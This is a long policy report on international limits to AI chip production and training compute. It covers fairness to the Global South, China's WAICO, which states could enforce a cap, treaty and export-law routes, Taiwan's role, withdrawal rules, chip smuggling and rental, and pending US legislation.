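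China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media, but many of them are weaker models. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China also has only three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres that companies had built or were building in July 2026. Chinese sources sometimes give higher figures. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes a Chinese engineer who puts China at 21% of "global computing capacity" and the United States at 46%, but that measure apparently includes ordinary computing as well as AI chips.

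About 79% of people live outside the United States and China, in countries that have bought about 18% of the AI compute. Per person, the United States has roughly 75 times as much as those countries do. The gap is even wider for the poorest countries, because the 18% includes Japan, Europe and the Gulf states.

People in countries with few chips can still use AI. A teacher in Nairobi, for example, can use a model that runs in Virginia. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), although the United States and China control most of the infrastructure. The fairness dispute is mainly about who may build such models and who can cut off other people's access to them.

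### Existing stocks would stay where they are

A limit on new chips would leave existing chips with their owners, and MIRI's draft would let those owners expand modestly. Suppose everyone could expand by 10% a year. If the compute sold since 2022 counts as 100 units, the United States would go from 72 units to 79.2 in the first year, while a country with 0.1 would go to 0.11. The American increase of 7.2 units would be 72 times the smaller country's original stock.

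The limits could also favour those who already have large models. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP without making anyone give up the larger models that already exist. American and Chinese companies could keep using their best models for decades, while a Brazilian company could not train anything as large. It could download some of the older models, but the leading American companies keep their most capable ones private. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which is how a late starter might otherwise catch up. This is probably the hardest of the fairness objections to answer.

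### The suppliers would write the rules

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would write the rules, at least at first. A few more countries would write an agreement among the supplier states, but none from Africa or Latin America. A commentary in China's state-run *Economic Daily* complains that developing countries are seriously under-represented in AI governance. Görgen makes a similar complaint about the standards body that the leading AI companies are planning without involving governments of the Global South.

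The countries that write the rules also choose the exceptions. MIRI's draft suggests medicine and self-driving cars as possible reasons to allow a larger training run. Tanzania might care more about crop disease or a model that works well in Swahili, and under this draft it would have to persuade the United States and China to allow an exception. This objection is much weaker against a UN agency in which Tanzania had a vote.

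### Strong states could escape the rules or misuse them

When the United States accepted the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol in 2009, it kept a "national security exclusion" that lets it bar inspectors from sensitive sites and information. If a chip agreement gave the United States the same exclusion, it could keep inspectors out of its military data centres while they searched India's.

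Powerful states have also used inspections for their own purposes. In the 1990s UN inspectors went to Iraq to find and destroy banned weapons. American intelligence used the mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications, as US newspapers revealed in 1999. Inspectors in data centres would see commercial secrets as well as military ones, so a host government would have good reason to fear similar spying.

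Many Americans who want to direct the supply of chips say openly that they want an advantage. In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy urge democracies to use a "narrow window to pull ahead" in AI infrastructure. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September that the United States would have 80% of the world's computing power by 2028, and called AI a strategic contest with China (IANS, *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*, 2026). Neither the paper nor Bessent was proposing a safety agreement, but a government that wants 80% of the world's computing power would be tempted to use a safety rule to get it.

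### Other countries would need permission

Under most proposals, a country without a chip industry could buy or rent computing power only for as long as someone else allowed it. The AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into tiers without consulting them, gave most of the world an early example of this.

A company can also lose a service it already depends on. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the email of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. India had not joined those sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service about a week later. A similar suspension would do much more harm to a government that ran its hospitals or tax office on rented AI.

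However, much of this dependence already exists without any agreed limit. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, models trade in AI computing among 85 countries. Hardware accounts for most of the cost of computing, and everyone buys it at world prices, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Slightly higher borrowing costs or slightly less customer trust can cancel out the benefit of cheap electricity. Lokshin finds that the main obstacles for energy-rich developing countries are weak institutions, poor access to finance and a lack of political alignment with buyers. Unlimited chip production would therefore not make Ethiopia a major exporter of computing power, though it might still help the country meet its own needs.

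### The nuclear treaty's two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how long resentment of an unequal agreement can last. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to become India's foreign minister, called this system "nuclear apartheid".

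Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the parties without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In return they got help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise in Article VI that every party would negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline and no limit on the number of warheads.

Governments have argued about this promise ever since. The nuclear states can point out that the number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now. Their critics reply that all five still have nuclear weapons and are modernising them. In a non-binding opinion in 1996, the International Court of Justice sided partly with the critics, advising that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as start them. The parties had already agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, so the states without weapons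 could no longer threaten to let it expire. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Chip-rich states might make a similar promise to share computing power later. That promise would be just as hard to enforce unless it specified dates and amounts.

The comparison makes chip limits look more unequal than they are in one way, because the nuclear treaty lets five countries keep the weapons it forbids to others, whereas MIRI's proposed ban on large training runs would apply to American and Chinese companies too. Unequal treaties can also benefit weaker states. In 1958 Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, began pressing the UN for an agreement against their spread, because it would be safer if fewer countries had them.

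China is an awkward spokesman for excluded countries because it is one of the five recognised nuclear states, and MIRI's draft would give it a veto that Kenya and Brazil would not have. Beijing might accept a bargain with Washington that excluded most of the Global South.

### China's alternative

For now, China is promoting the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, and the organisation is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Ten of the 29 countries are African and twelve are Asian (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization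 founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to China's state broadcaster.

By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. On 6 November, the Chinese legislature approved the agreement, making China the first country to ratify it. According to international law professor Magliveras (2026), the agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it then needed two more.

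WAICO's formal rules give small countries a better deal than MIRI's draft would. Any state can apply to join, and every member has a seat on the Council, which tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, so no member has a veto. But Magliveras calls WAICO a project that one state devised and has so far carried out, and China will probably have a lot of influence as its sponsor and host.

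WAICO would do little to limit AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, coordinating standards and encouraging open-source development. It covers only civilian uses, and none of its listed functions involves inspecting data centres, capping chips or punishing anyone. It would also struggle to give members many chips, because Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia. Members are more likely to get Chinese models and technical training.

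Countries can join WAICO and still support stricter controls. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both its founding agreement and the Finnish-led call for control of frontier AI. They may simply want a seat in whichever organisation becomes influential.

### What the leaders would lose

Supporters of limits reply that a cap on training would restrict the leaders most. At 40% of top speed, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. Those chips would cost about $34 million at the H100's launch price, within reach of many governments and universities. OpenAI has about 1,700 times as much compute, but it could not train a larger model under MIRI's ordinary limit. So a cap on training could narrow the gap between countries, even if nobody redistributed chips.

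The level of such a cap determines how fair it is. If governments set it at the size of today's largest training runs, the leaders would have to stop there while others caught up. If they set it much lower, as MIRI proposes, the leaders would keep models that nobody else could match. MIRI wants the low limit for safety, to keep more countries from reaching the frontier. But a low limit would leave the world less equal unless the leaders also retired or shared their largest models. OpenAI's extra chips would still let it serve far more customers than a small rival could.

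### Power concentrates without limits too

The leaders are also pulling further ahead without any international limit. According to Sun Media's account of Epoch AI's figures, the United States took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% since 2022. The five American companies that own the most compute have been raising their share as well. Epoch AI expects that the top AI developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

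Chips are already scarce. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls chip production a "binding constraint" on the growth of AI computing. It says the shortage gives the United States more leverage and that rising costs could price out researchers. Countries without chips therefore already face high prices and American licensing, and have no say in either. An agency with published standards and an appeals process could improve their position even if most of the chips stayed in America.

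If supporters of limits are right that AI could be catastrophic, countries with few AI chips would share the danger while getting little of the profit from building it. Kenya's government, for example, could reasonably want a cap on frontier training and still refuse to join a council on which it had no vote.

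## Who must agree, and how limits become binding on companies

Which countries must agree depends on whether the agreement limits the production of new AI chips or the use of chips that companies already own. A limit on production would fail without Taiwan, but it could still work without Kenya, which makes neither AI chips nor the equipment for making them. Any country with enough chips could break a cap on training, so all such countries would have to agree to it.

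### What each state could block

| State | What it could block alone | What it would give up by joining |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia's designs, chip-design software, and many foreign goods made with American technology | Part of its lead in AI, and much of Nvidia's growth |
| Taiwan | Most fabrication and packaging of advanced chips | Growth in its most important industry, and perhaps some of its value to allies |
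| Netherlands | New EUV machines, and parts and repairs for old ones | Some of ASML's sales |
| Japan | Silicon wafers and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing circuits | Sales of materials and machines |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Memory sales during a shortage |
| China | Gallium, germanium and rare earths, and access to its own data centres | Its chance of catching up by building more |

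Taiwan could cut the supply of new processors within months. A Dutch ban on selling EUV machines would hardly change this year's output, because existing plants already have theirs, but it would stop most new plants. The existing machines would also fail eventually without ASML's parts and engineers.

A government that withholds chipmaking materials probably gains bargaining power for a year or two, but not lasting control. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Japan's Shin-Etsu and SUMCO as major wafer suppliers, and three Japanese firms as important makers of photoresists and related materials. But when Japan tightened export licensing to South Korea for photoresists and two other chemicals in 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, South Korean chipmakers kept their plants running and looked for other suppliers.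 Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

China has similar leverage. A Chinese rule bars most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, though Beijing has suspended it until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China could make chips and chipmaking machines more expensive, but it could not quickly stop production in Taiwan.

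### The smallest group that could limit supply

Taiwan alone could cut the world's supply of advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that TSMC's dominance in packaging makes production easy enough to monitor and, in the worst case, to halt. They also think nobody could build a secret plant for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex.

Keeping supply down would take more states. If Taiwan halved TSMC's output at home, customers would turn to Samsung in South Korea, and to Intel and TSMC's own plants in the United States, so those two governments would have to apply the limit too. The Netherlands would also have to join, or ASML could equip new plants elsewhere. Japan would soon have to join these four, because it is paying a new company, Rapidus, to make advanced chips.

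These governments would have few factories to watch. Scher and Thiergart put the number of fabrication plants needed for AI chips at fewer than 20. A simple count of chips could start with agreement among even fewer governments. Belfield suggests a minimal registry with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Five are American and one is Taiwanese, so two governments could require all the reports.

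The four could limit AI chips without China at first, but not for long. Huawei's output this year is less than 4% of Nvidia's. If the four froze Nvidia's output and Huawei doubled its own every year, Huawei would overtake Nvidia in the fifth year. Doubling that fast would be hard without EUV machines, but a limit meant to last for decades would eventually need China's consent.

### The larger group needed to limit use

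For chips already sold, the states that matter are the ones where the chips are. The United States and China have about 82% of the AI compute sold since 2022. Whether their consent would be enough depends on how low the cap is:

| Cap on one training run | H100s needed to reach it in about a month, at 40% of top speed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000,000 |

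Very few countries could break a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, so an agreement between the United States and China might cover nearly all of them. But a cluster of 1,000 AI chips could break MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. If other countries have 18% of the roughly 20 million AI chips that existed in late 2025, they could form 3,600 such clusters. A low cap therefore needs almost universal consent, especially from the countries that would have no vote on MIRI's council.

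Limits on chip use also need verification technology that isn't ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. A limit on chip production could start sooner and with fewer signatories.

### Four ways to make a limit law

International agreements bind governments, so Nvidia or TSMC has to obey a chip limit only when a government with jurisdiction over it puts the limit into its own law.

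| Route | Who must obey | How fast | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, then national laws | Companies in states that join | Usually years | A state withdraws, or its legislature repeals the law |
| Security Council resolution, then national laws | UN members, and companies under their laws | Months to adopt, often years to apply | The Council passes another resolution |
| Coordinated export laws | Exporters in each participating state | Weeks to months | Any government changes its own rules |
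| US rules on foreign-made goods | Companies abroad that use American technology | Weeks to months | Washington changes the rules, or companies replace the technology |

**Treaties** are the slowest route. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, the Senate approved it in April 1997, and Congress passed the law applying it to companies in October 1998. If annual sales of AI compute kept doubling every nine months, they would grow about 200-fold over the same nearly six years.

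The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent. It capped production, as a chip treaty might, and the US government divided the national cap into allowances for individual manufacturers. Congress wrote the limits into the Clean Air Act in 1990. But DuPont, the largest manufacturer of the chemicals, expected to sell substitutes for them, while Nvidia has no obvious substitute for AI chips to sell.

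American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, but a statute stays in force until Congress repeals it. A chip limit written into a statute could therefore outlast American membership of the treaty that required it. Forcing owners to move or give up chips might be expensive. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public use, but the Constitution requires it to compensate the owners.

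**A UN Security Council resolution** could bind states that never signed a treaty. The model is *Resolution 1540* (2004), which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. It orders all states to ban such groups from making or acquiring these weapons, to account for and secure related materials, and to control exports. The Council adopted it unanimously, seven months after President George W. Bush asked for such a measure, though Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* says it "was not easily adopted".

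A UN Security Council resolution could order every state to register AI chips and license large training runs, but some governments follow such orders slowly. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 on weapons of mass destruction, called for first reports within six months, and dozens of states had still not sent one after two years. It also defines a "non-State actor" as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If a chip resolution copied that wording, a government could argue that its approval exempted a favoured company.

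Any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto such a resolution, but if it passed, any of them could also block its repeal. For now, the Council is far from attempting to pass such limits. It has debated AI repeatedly but remains "institutionally unwired" to deal with the risks, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*.

**Coordinated export laws** are much quicker, since each government only has to add the same goods to its own control list. They are also easy to drop, so a chip limit that rested only on export rules could disappear in the next trade deal. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its lists. Six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension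 of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027, without prior notice or public comment. The same day, China said it would keep its wider rare-earth controls suspended for two more months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

Export law covers only goods that cross a border, so American export controls can't stop an American company from buying chips for a data centre in Texas. Taiwan's export controls could stop the purchase if TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, because the chips would have to leave the island.

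**US export law covers some foreign-made goods.** The foreign direct product rule can apply to a chip made abroad if its maker used certain American technology, software or factory equipment. Other rules cover foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American parts. When the rules apply to a TSMC chip and its buyer, TSMC needs a license from the Commerce Department, even to sell a chip made in Taiwan to a buyer in Asia. TSMC complies because the US government could otherwise fine it or cut off its American machines and software, and it stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020 for this reason.

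### The dispute over the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would extend this power. It would give the US government 150 days to judge whether allies had matched American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to their equipment. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) quotes Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma telling parliament that the country "will not have its policies dictated to it". The MATCH Act is much more likely to pass now that it is part of the annual defence bill, and Sjoerdsma wants Congress to take it out.

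On 2 December, Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the US bill to curb ASML's exports "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026). *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026) reports that Jetten plans to raise the bill at the G20 summit in Miami and that French President Emmanuel Macron has called for European solidarity. Both accounts come from Chinese state media, which have an interest in stressing the quarrel, but *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the Dutch government's objection.

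The Dutch are resisting a measure aimed at China, so they might still accept a limit that applied equally to American companies. If they refused, Washington could probably force ASML to comply. In 2018 the European Union barred its companies from obeying renewed American sanctions on Iran, but many large ones left Iran because they needed the American market more than Iran's. Washington also has leverage over ASML because the company makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. Coercion would make an agreement harder to enforce, though, because the Dutch government would have to admit inspectors and share information, and a government under threat will cooperate as little as it can.

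### How Taiwan could take part

Taiwan is not a UN member, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Beijing could sign a treaty that it considered binding on Taiwan, but it does not control TSMC's plants. The IAEA has dealt with the same difficulty in Taiwan for more than fifty years, and MIRI's draft cites the agency's inspections there as a precedent.

In 1955 the United States agreed to provide Taiwan with nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and kept the right to check how Taiwan used it. In 1964 the two governments asked the IAEA to do the checking. They signed a replacement agreement with the agency in December 1971, six weeks after the UN gave China's seat to Beijing. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA, but the inspections continued.

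Under the 1971 agreement, published as the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), the United States suspends its own inspection rights over every item on the agency's list. If the agency can no longer safeguard an item, that item comes off the list and the American rights resume, so Taiwan cannot escape inspection just by obstructing the agency.

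Taiwan accepted the stricter inspections of the Additional Protocol in 1998 through an exchange of letters, according to its Nuclear Safety Commission. Its present nuclear agreement with the United States dates from 2014. The American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart, TECRO, signed it as unofficial offices, so neither government had to recognise the other. The same channel already handles trade in chips. BowerGroupAsia's *US, Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* describes a semiconductor memorandum and a wider trade agreement from early 2026.

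A chip agreement could copy the nuclear agreement covering Taiwan. The United States would supply chipmaking machines and design software on condition that it could inspect the plants, then hand the inspections to an agency. This looks legally workable but has two serious problems. First, China would not want American inspectors as the only fallback, and Taiwan would probably refuse Chinese ones. Second, inspectors under the nuclear agreement check only that Taiwan does not use the listed items for military purposes, whereas a chip limit would restrict how much Taiwan's main industry could sell.

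Inspections alone did not keep Taiwan from seeking nuclear weapons either. It ran a secret programme until 1988, when a senior scientist defected to the United States and Washington made Taiwan shut it down. The arrangement worked in the end because Taiwan depended on American protection. Taiwan still depends on that protection, but the United States now also depends on Taiwan for chips.

### From treaty text to one factory's quota

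Article VI of MIRI's draft, which allows a yearly cap on chip production, leaves the steps below the Executive Council open. They might look like this:

1. The Council caps world production at 10 million H100-equivalents a year and allots 9 million to plants in Taiwan.
2. Taiwan accepts the figure in an agreement with the United States and the technical body.
3. Taiwan's legislature makes it illegal to produce AI chips without a license, and a ministry licenses TSMC to make 9 million H100-equivalents.
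4. TSMC assigns half of these to one factory. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips, so such a large share is realistic.
5. The factory converts its 4.5 million into wafers. If each wafer yields 50 H100-equivalents, it may process 90,000 wafers a year, or 7,500 a month.

The last step would need constant revision. If a new design doubled the computing power from each wafer, the factory's quota would have to fall to 3,750 wafers a month. The third step is the most likely to fail, because neither the Council nor the United States can vote in Taiwan's legislature. TSMC's plants in Arizona would need a separate quota under American law, because the company could otherwise shift production there.

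Nvidia would not need its own quota. The limit would leave it short of chips, since no licensed factory could make more of them.

### What a state could keep on leaving

Weapons treaties usually let a party leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and MIRI's draft would require 12 months. During that time, the departing state would have to send its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking machines to places the Council approved, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they readily found.

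North Korea shows why some want stricter rules on leaving an agreement. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, kept its reactor and plutonium, and tested a bomb in 2006. The agreement on Taiwan's nuclear material is stricter. Any party can end it with six months' notice, but safeguards continue on plutonium and similar material already produced.

A government that left the agreement to train a forbidden model would have little reason to surrender its chips, and a large data centre could exceed MIRI's limit within hours. The year's notice would therefore help only if inspectors stayed in the data centres throughout.

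What a state kept if it left the agreement would depend on its place in the supply chain. A country that rented computing power from abroad would keep almost nothing. One that imported chips would have an ageing stock, and Taiwan would have factories that still needed Dutch parts and Japanese materials. The United States, whose consent matters most, would find it easiest to leave because it would keep most of the world's AI compute, its own chip designs and some advanced factories.

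Scher and colleagues mention ways to make leaving harder, but do not include them in the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's chips, or put important data centres in third countries. New chips could also need regular approval from several parties to keep working, so a state that left would own chips it could not use. Such secure locks may take two to five years to develop.

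## Can chip supply be kept within agreed limits?

A limit on chips works only if the chips stay where the rules allow. The closest precedent is the American effort, since October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips out of China. China never agreed to those controls, so its government has had no reason to punish people who evade them. Smuggling should therefore be less common under a treaty that China had joined. But the American controls let American companies keep buying as many chips as they liked, while a worldwide limit would create shortages, and probably a black market, in every country.

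### Rules that kept changing

The first American rule covered chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned A100 and H100 but had slower links. Both were legal, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. A year after the first rule, the United States removed link speed from the criteria. Nvidia then designed the H20. It had about 15% of the H100's speed at 8-bit arithmetic, but its faster connection to memory made it good at running models.

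| Date | American decision | Best Nvidia AI chip China could then buy legally |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans the A100 and H100 | A800, then H800 |
| October 2023 | Bans the A800 and H800 | H20 |
| April 2025 | Requires a license for the H20 | Nothing comparable |
| July 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 | H20 |
| December 2025 | Agrees to license the H200 | H200, once licenses arrived in May 2026 |

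An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the last decision raised the permitted speed almost sevenfold, a bigger change than any smuggler could make. An international agency would face the same pressure from companies every time it revised its limits, and a single exemption could undo what years of inspections had achieved.

Few H200s reached China. They brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had stopped selling them there by December. Beijing seems to have done more than Washington to keep sales low. Reuters reported in January that the Chinese authorities had told customs officers not to let the H200 in.

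### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

A limit on total supply can tolerate some smuggling that would defeat a low cap on training. If an agency capped world production at 10 million H100-equivalents a year, a leak of 140,000 H100s would be 1.4% of the cap, which most regulators would consider a success. But the same chips could form 140 clusters, each able to exceed MIRI's cap on training runs in about a month.

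In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to their part in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. The three allegedly sent many of the servers on to China and set up thousands of dummy servers for auditors to count. Treaty inspectors would therefore have to test that the chips work as well as count the servers.

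The case with the most political effect involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect the former executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

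Huang resigned over the reports in November, but Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November while continuing its own investigation. Some coverage still describes him as having left. In his written testimony to the Senate on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied giving the woman any confidential information and said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

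Huang's account of how smuggling works matters more for a treaty than the scandal does. He told senators that computers containing Nvidia's chips are being smuggled. He thinks this happens after Nvidia has sold the chips to computer makers, who build them into systems for data centres and cloud providers. The users of those systems are not Nvidia's customers. His written testimony concludes that "no company alone can stop smuggling". That is probably right, although Nvidia has an obvious interest in sharing the blame. A chip may pass through a computer maker, a dealer and a data-centre owner in three countries, and only governments can search all of them.

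A more damaging leak occurred at the factory. According to a 2025 CSIS analysis, TSMC made more than two million processors for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, believing they were for another customer. Huawei joins two of these processors to make one Ascend 910C, so they were enough for about a million chips, seven times Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of the number smuggled in a year. TSMC made this mistake despite having few plants and very good records.

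The United States now requires chip factories to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. A November 2026 rule makes that presumption harder to overcome when the chip's designer lacks American approval, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A production quota would need a similar presumption, because a company could otherwise have AI chips made by labelling them as other processors.

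### Rented chips

A Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia instead of smuggling them into China. Its engineers send their data and instructions to a data centre there and get the trained model back. For most of the past four years this was legal, because the controls applied to the export of goods.

In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives of training data, which they used on about 300 rented servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, enough to exceed MIRI's cap in under two weeks if they were H100s. In March 2026 the newspaper reported that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s. There seems to be no comparable estimate of the total number of chips Chinese developers have rented, but renting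 may well have given them more of the latest chips than smuggling has.

The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau says its new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a license for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Because of the smuggling risk, it also requires a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

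The rule depends on knowing who the customer is. A Chinese developer could rent capacity through a new company in another country that hides its ownership, much as Huawei did at TSMC. Reuters reported in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) that Chinese AI companies were already trying to rent more capacity abroad before the rule came out, because they expected tighter restrictions.

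Renting chips would be easier to police under a treaty that put every large cluster in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check the work running on the chips, so a forbidden training run would be a violation no matter who ordered it. The American rule has to rely much more on the customer's nationality.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed four bills that would close some of these gaps. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three of them by name and would do much of what the fourth was meant to do.

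| Bill | What it would do | In the defence bill? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equals to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Yes |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | Yes |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, and apply American rules to their equipment if they don't | Yes, in a softer form |
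| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad | Not by name, but the text requires a license for remote access |

The softened MATCH Act differs from the earlier version mostly on repairs. Faisal reports that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas the earlier version banned such work outright. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), says the bill would still end exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today, if those tools use American technology.

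None of this was law by 9 December. The House could vote on the bill that week, but the Senate and the president would still have to approve it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one looks likely to pass. But Congress removed a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from last year's version after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

Industry groups oppose the bills. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, argued in September that tracking would make foreign buyers distrust American products, according to Roll Call. An agency could partly address this objection, since buyers might mind an international register less than one that only the US government could read.

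The AI Overwatch Act would also limit any bargain with China, because a president could not deliver Blackwell chips in return for Chinese inspections while the ban lasted. The ban would, however, make it harder for a president to give up American controls for little in return.

### If China had agreed to the limit

China could do a lot to stop smuggling if it wanted to. American authorities can prosecute a dealer in Texas, but only Chinese police can search a warehouse in Shenzhen. The treatment of the H200 also suggests Chinese customs officers can keep a chip out when told to. Under a treaty, China would also have to declare Huawei's output, which outsiders now have to estimate.

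An agency enforcing a worldwide quota would also have to limit American buyers. Export controls provide no practice in limiting Microsoft or OpenAI, which together have far more money than any smuggling ring. If the quota doubled the price of chips, people would be tempted to smuggle them into the United States.

The worst case would be a government that signed the agreement and then cheated. Most known smugglers are traders who leave behind invoices, customs forms and resentful partners. A state could issue false papers for its own secret programme and order its police not to investigate. We can therefore learn a fair amount about private cheating from the record since 2022, but very little about cheating by governments.

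### What China can make for itself

A supply limit also fails if the excluded country can replace what it can't buy. Huawei is the Chinese company most likely to do this, and SMIC makes most of Huawei's processors. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it uses older machines that print with deep ultraviolet light. That light has a wavelength about 14 times longer, so SMIC has to expose some layers of a chip several times to draw fine enough lines. Each extra step adds cost and another chance to ruin the chip. SMIC has used this method to make processors two or three generations behind TSMC's best, but making them in large volumes is expensive.

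Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. A 910C has about four-fifths of the H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic, so that would be roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei is growing more slowly than Nvidia. McGuire estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

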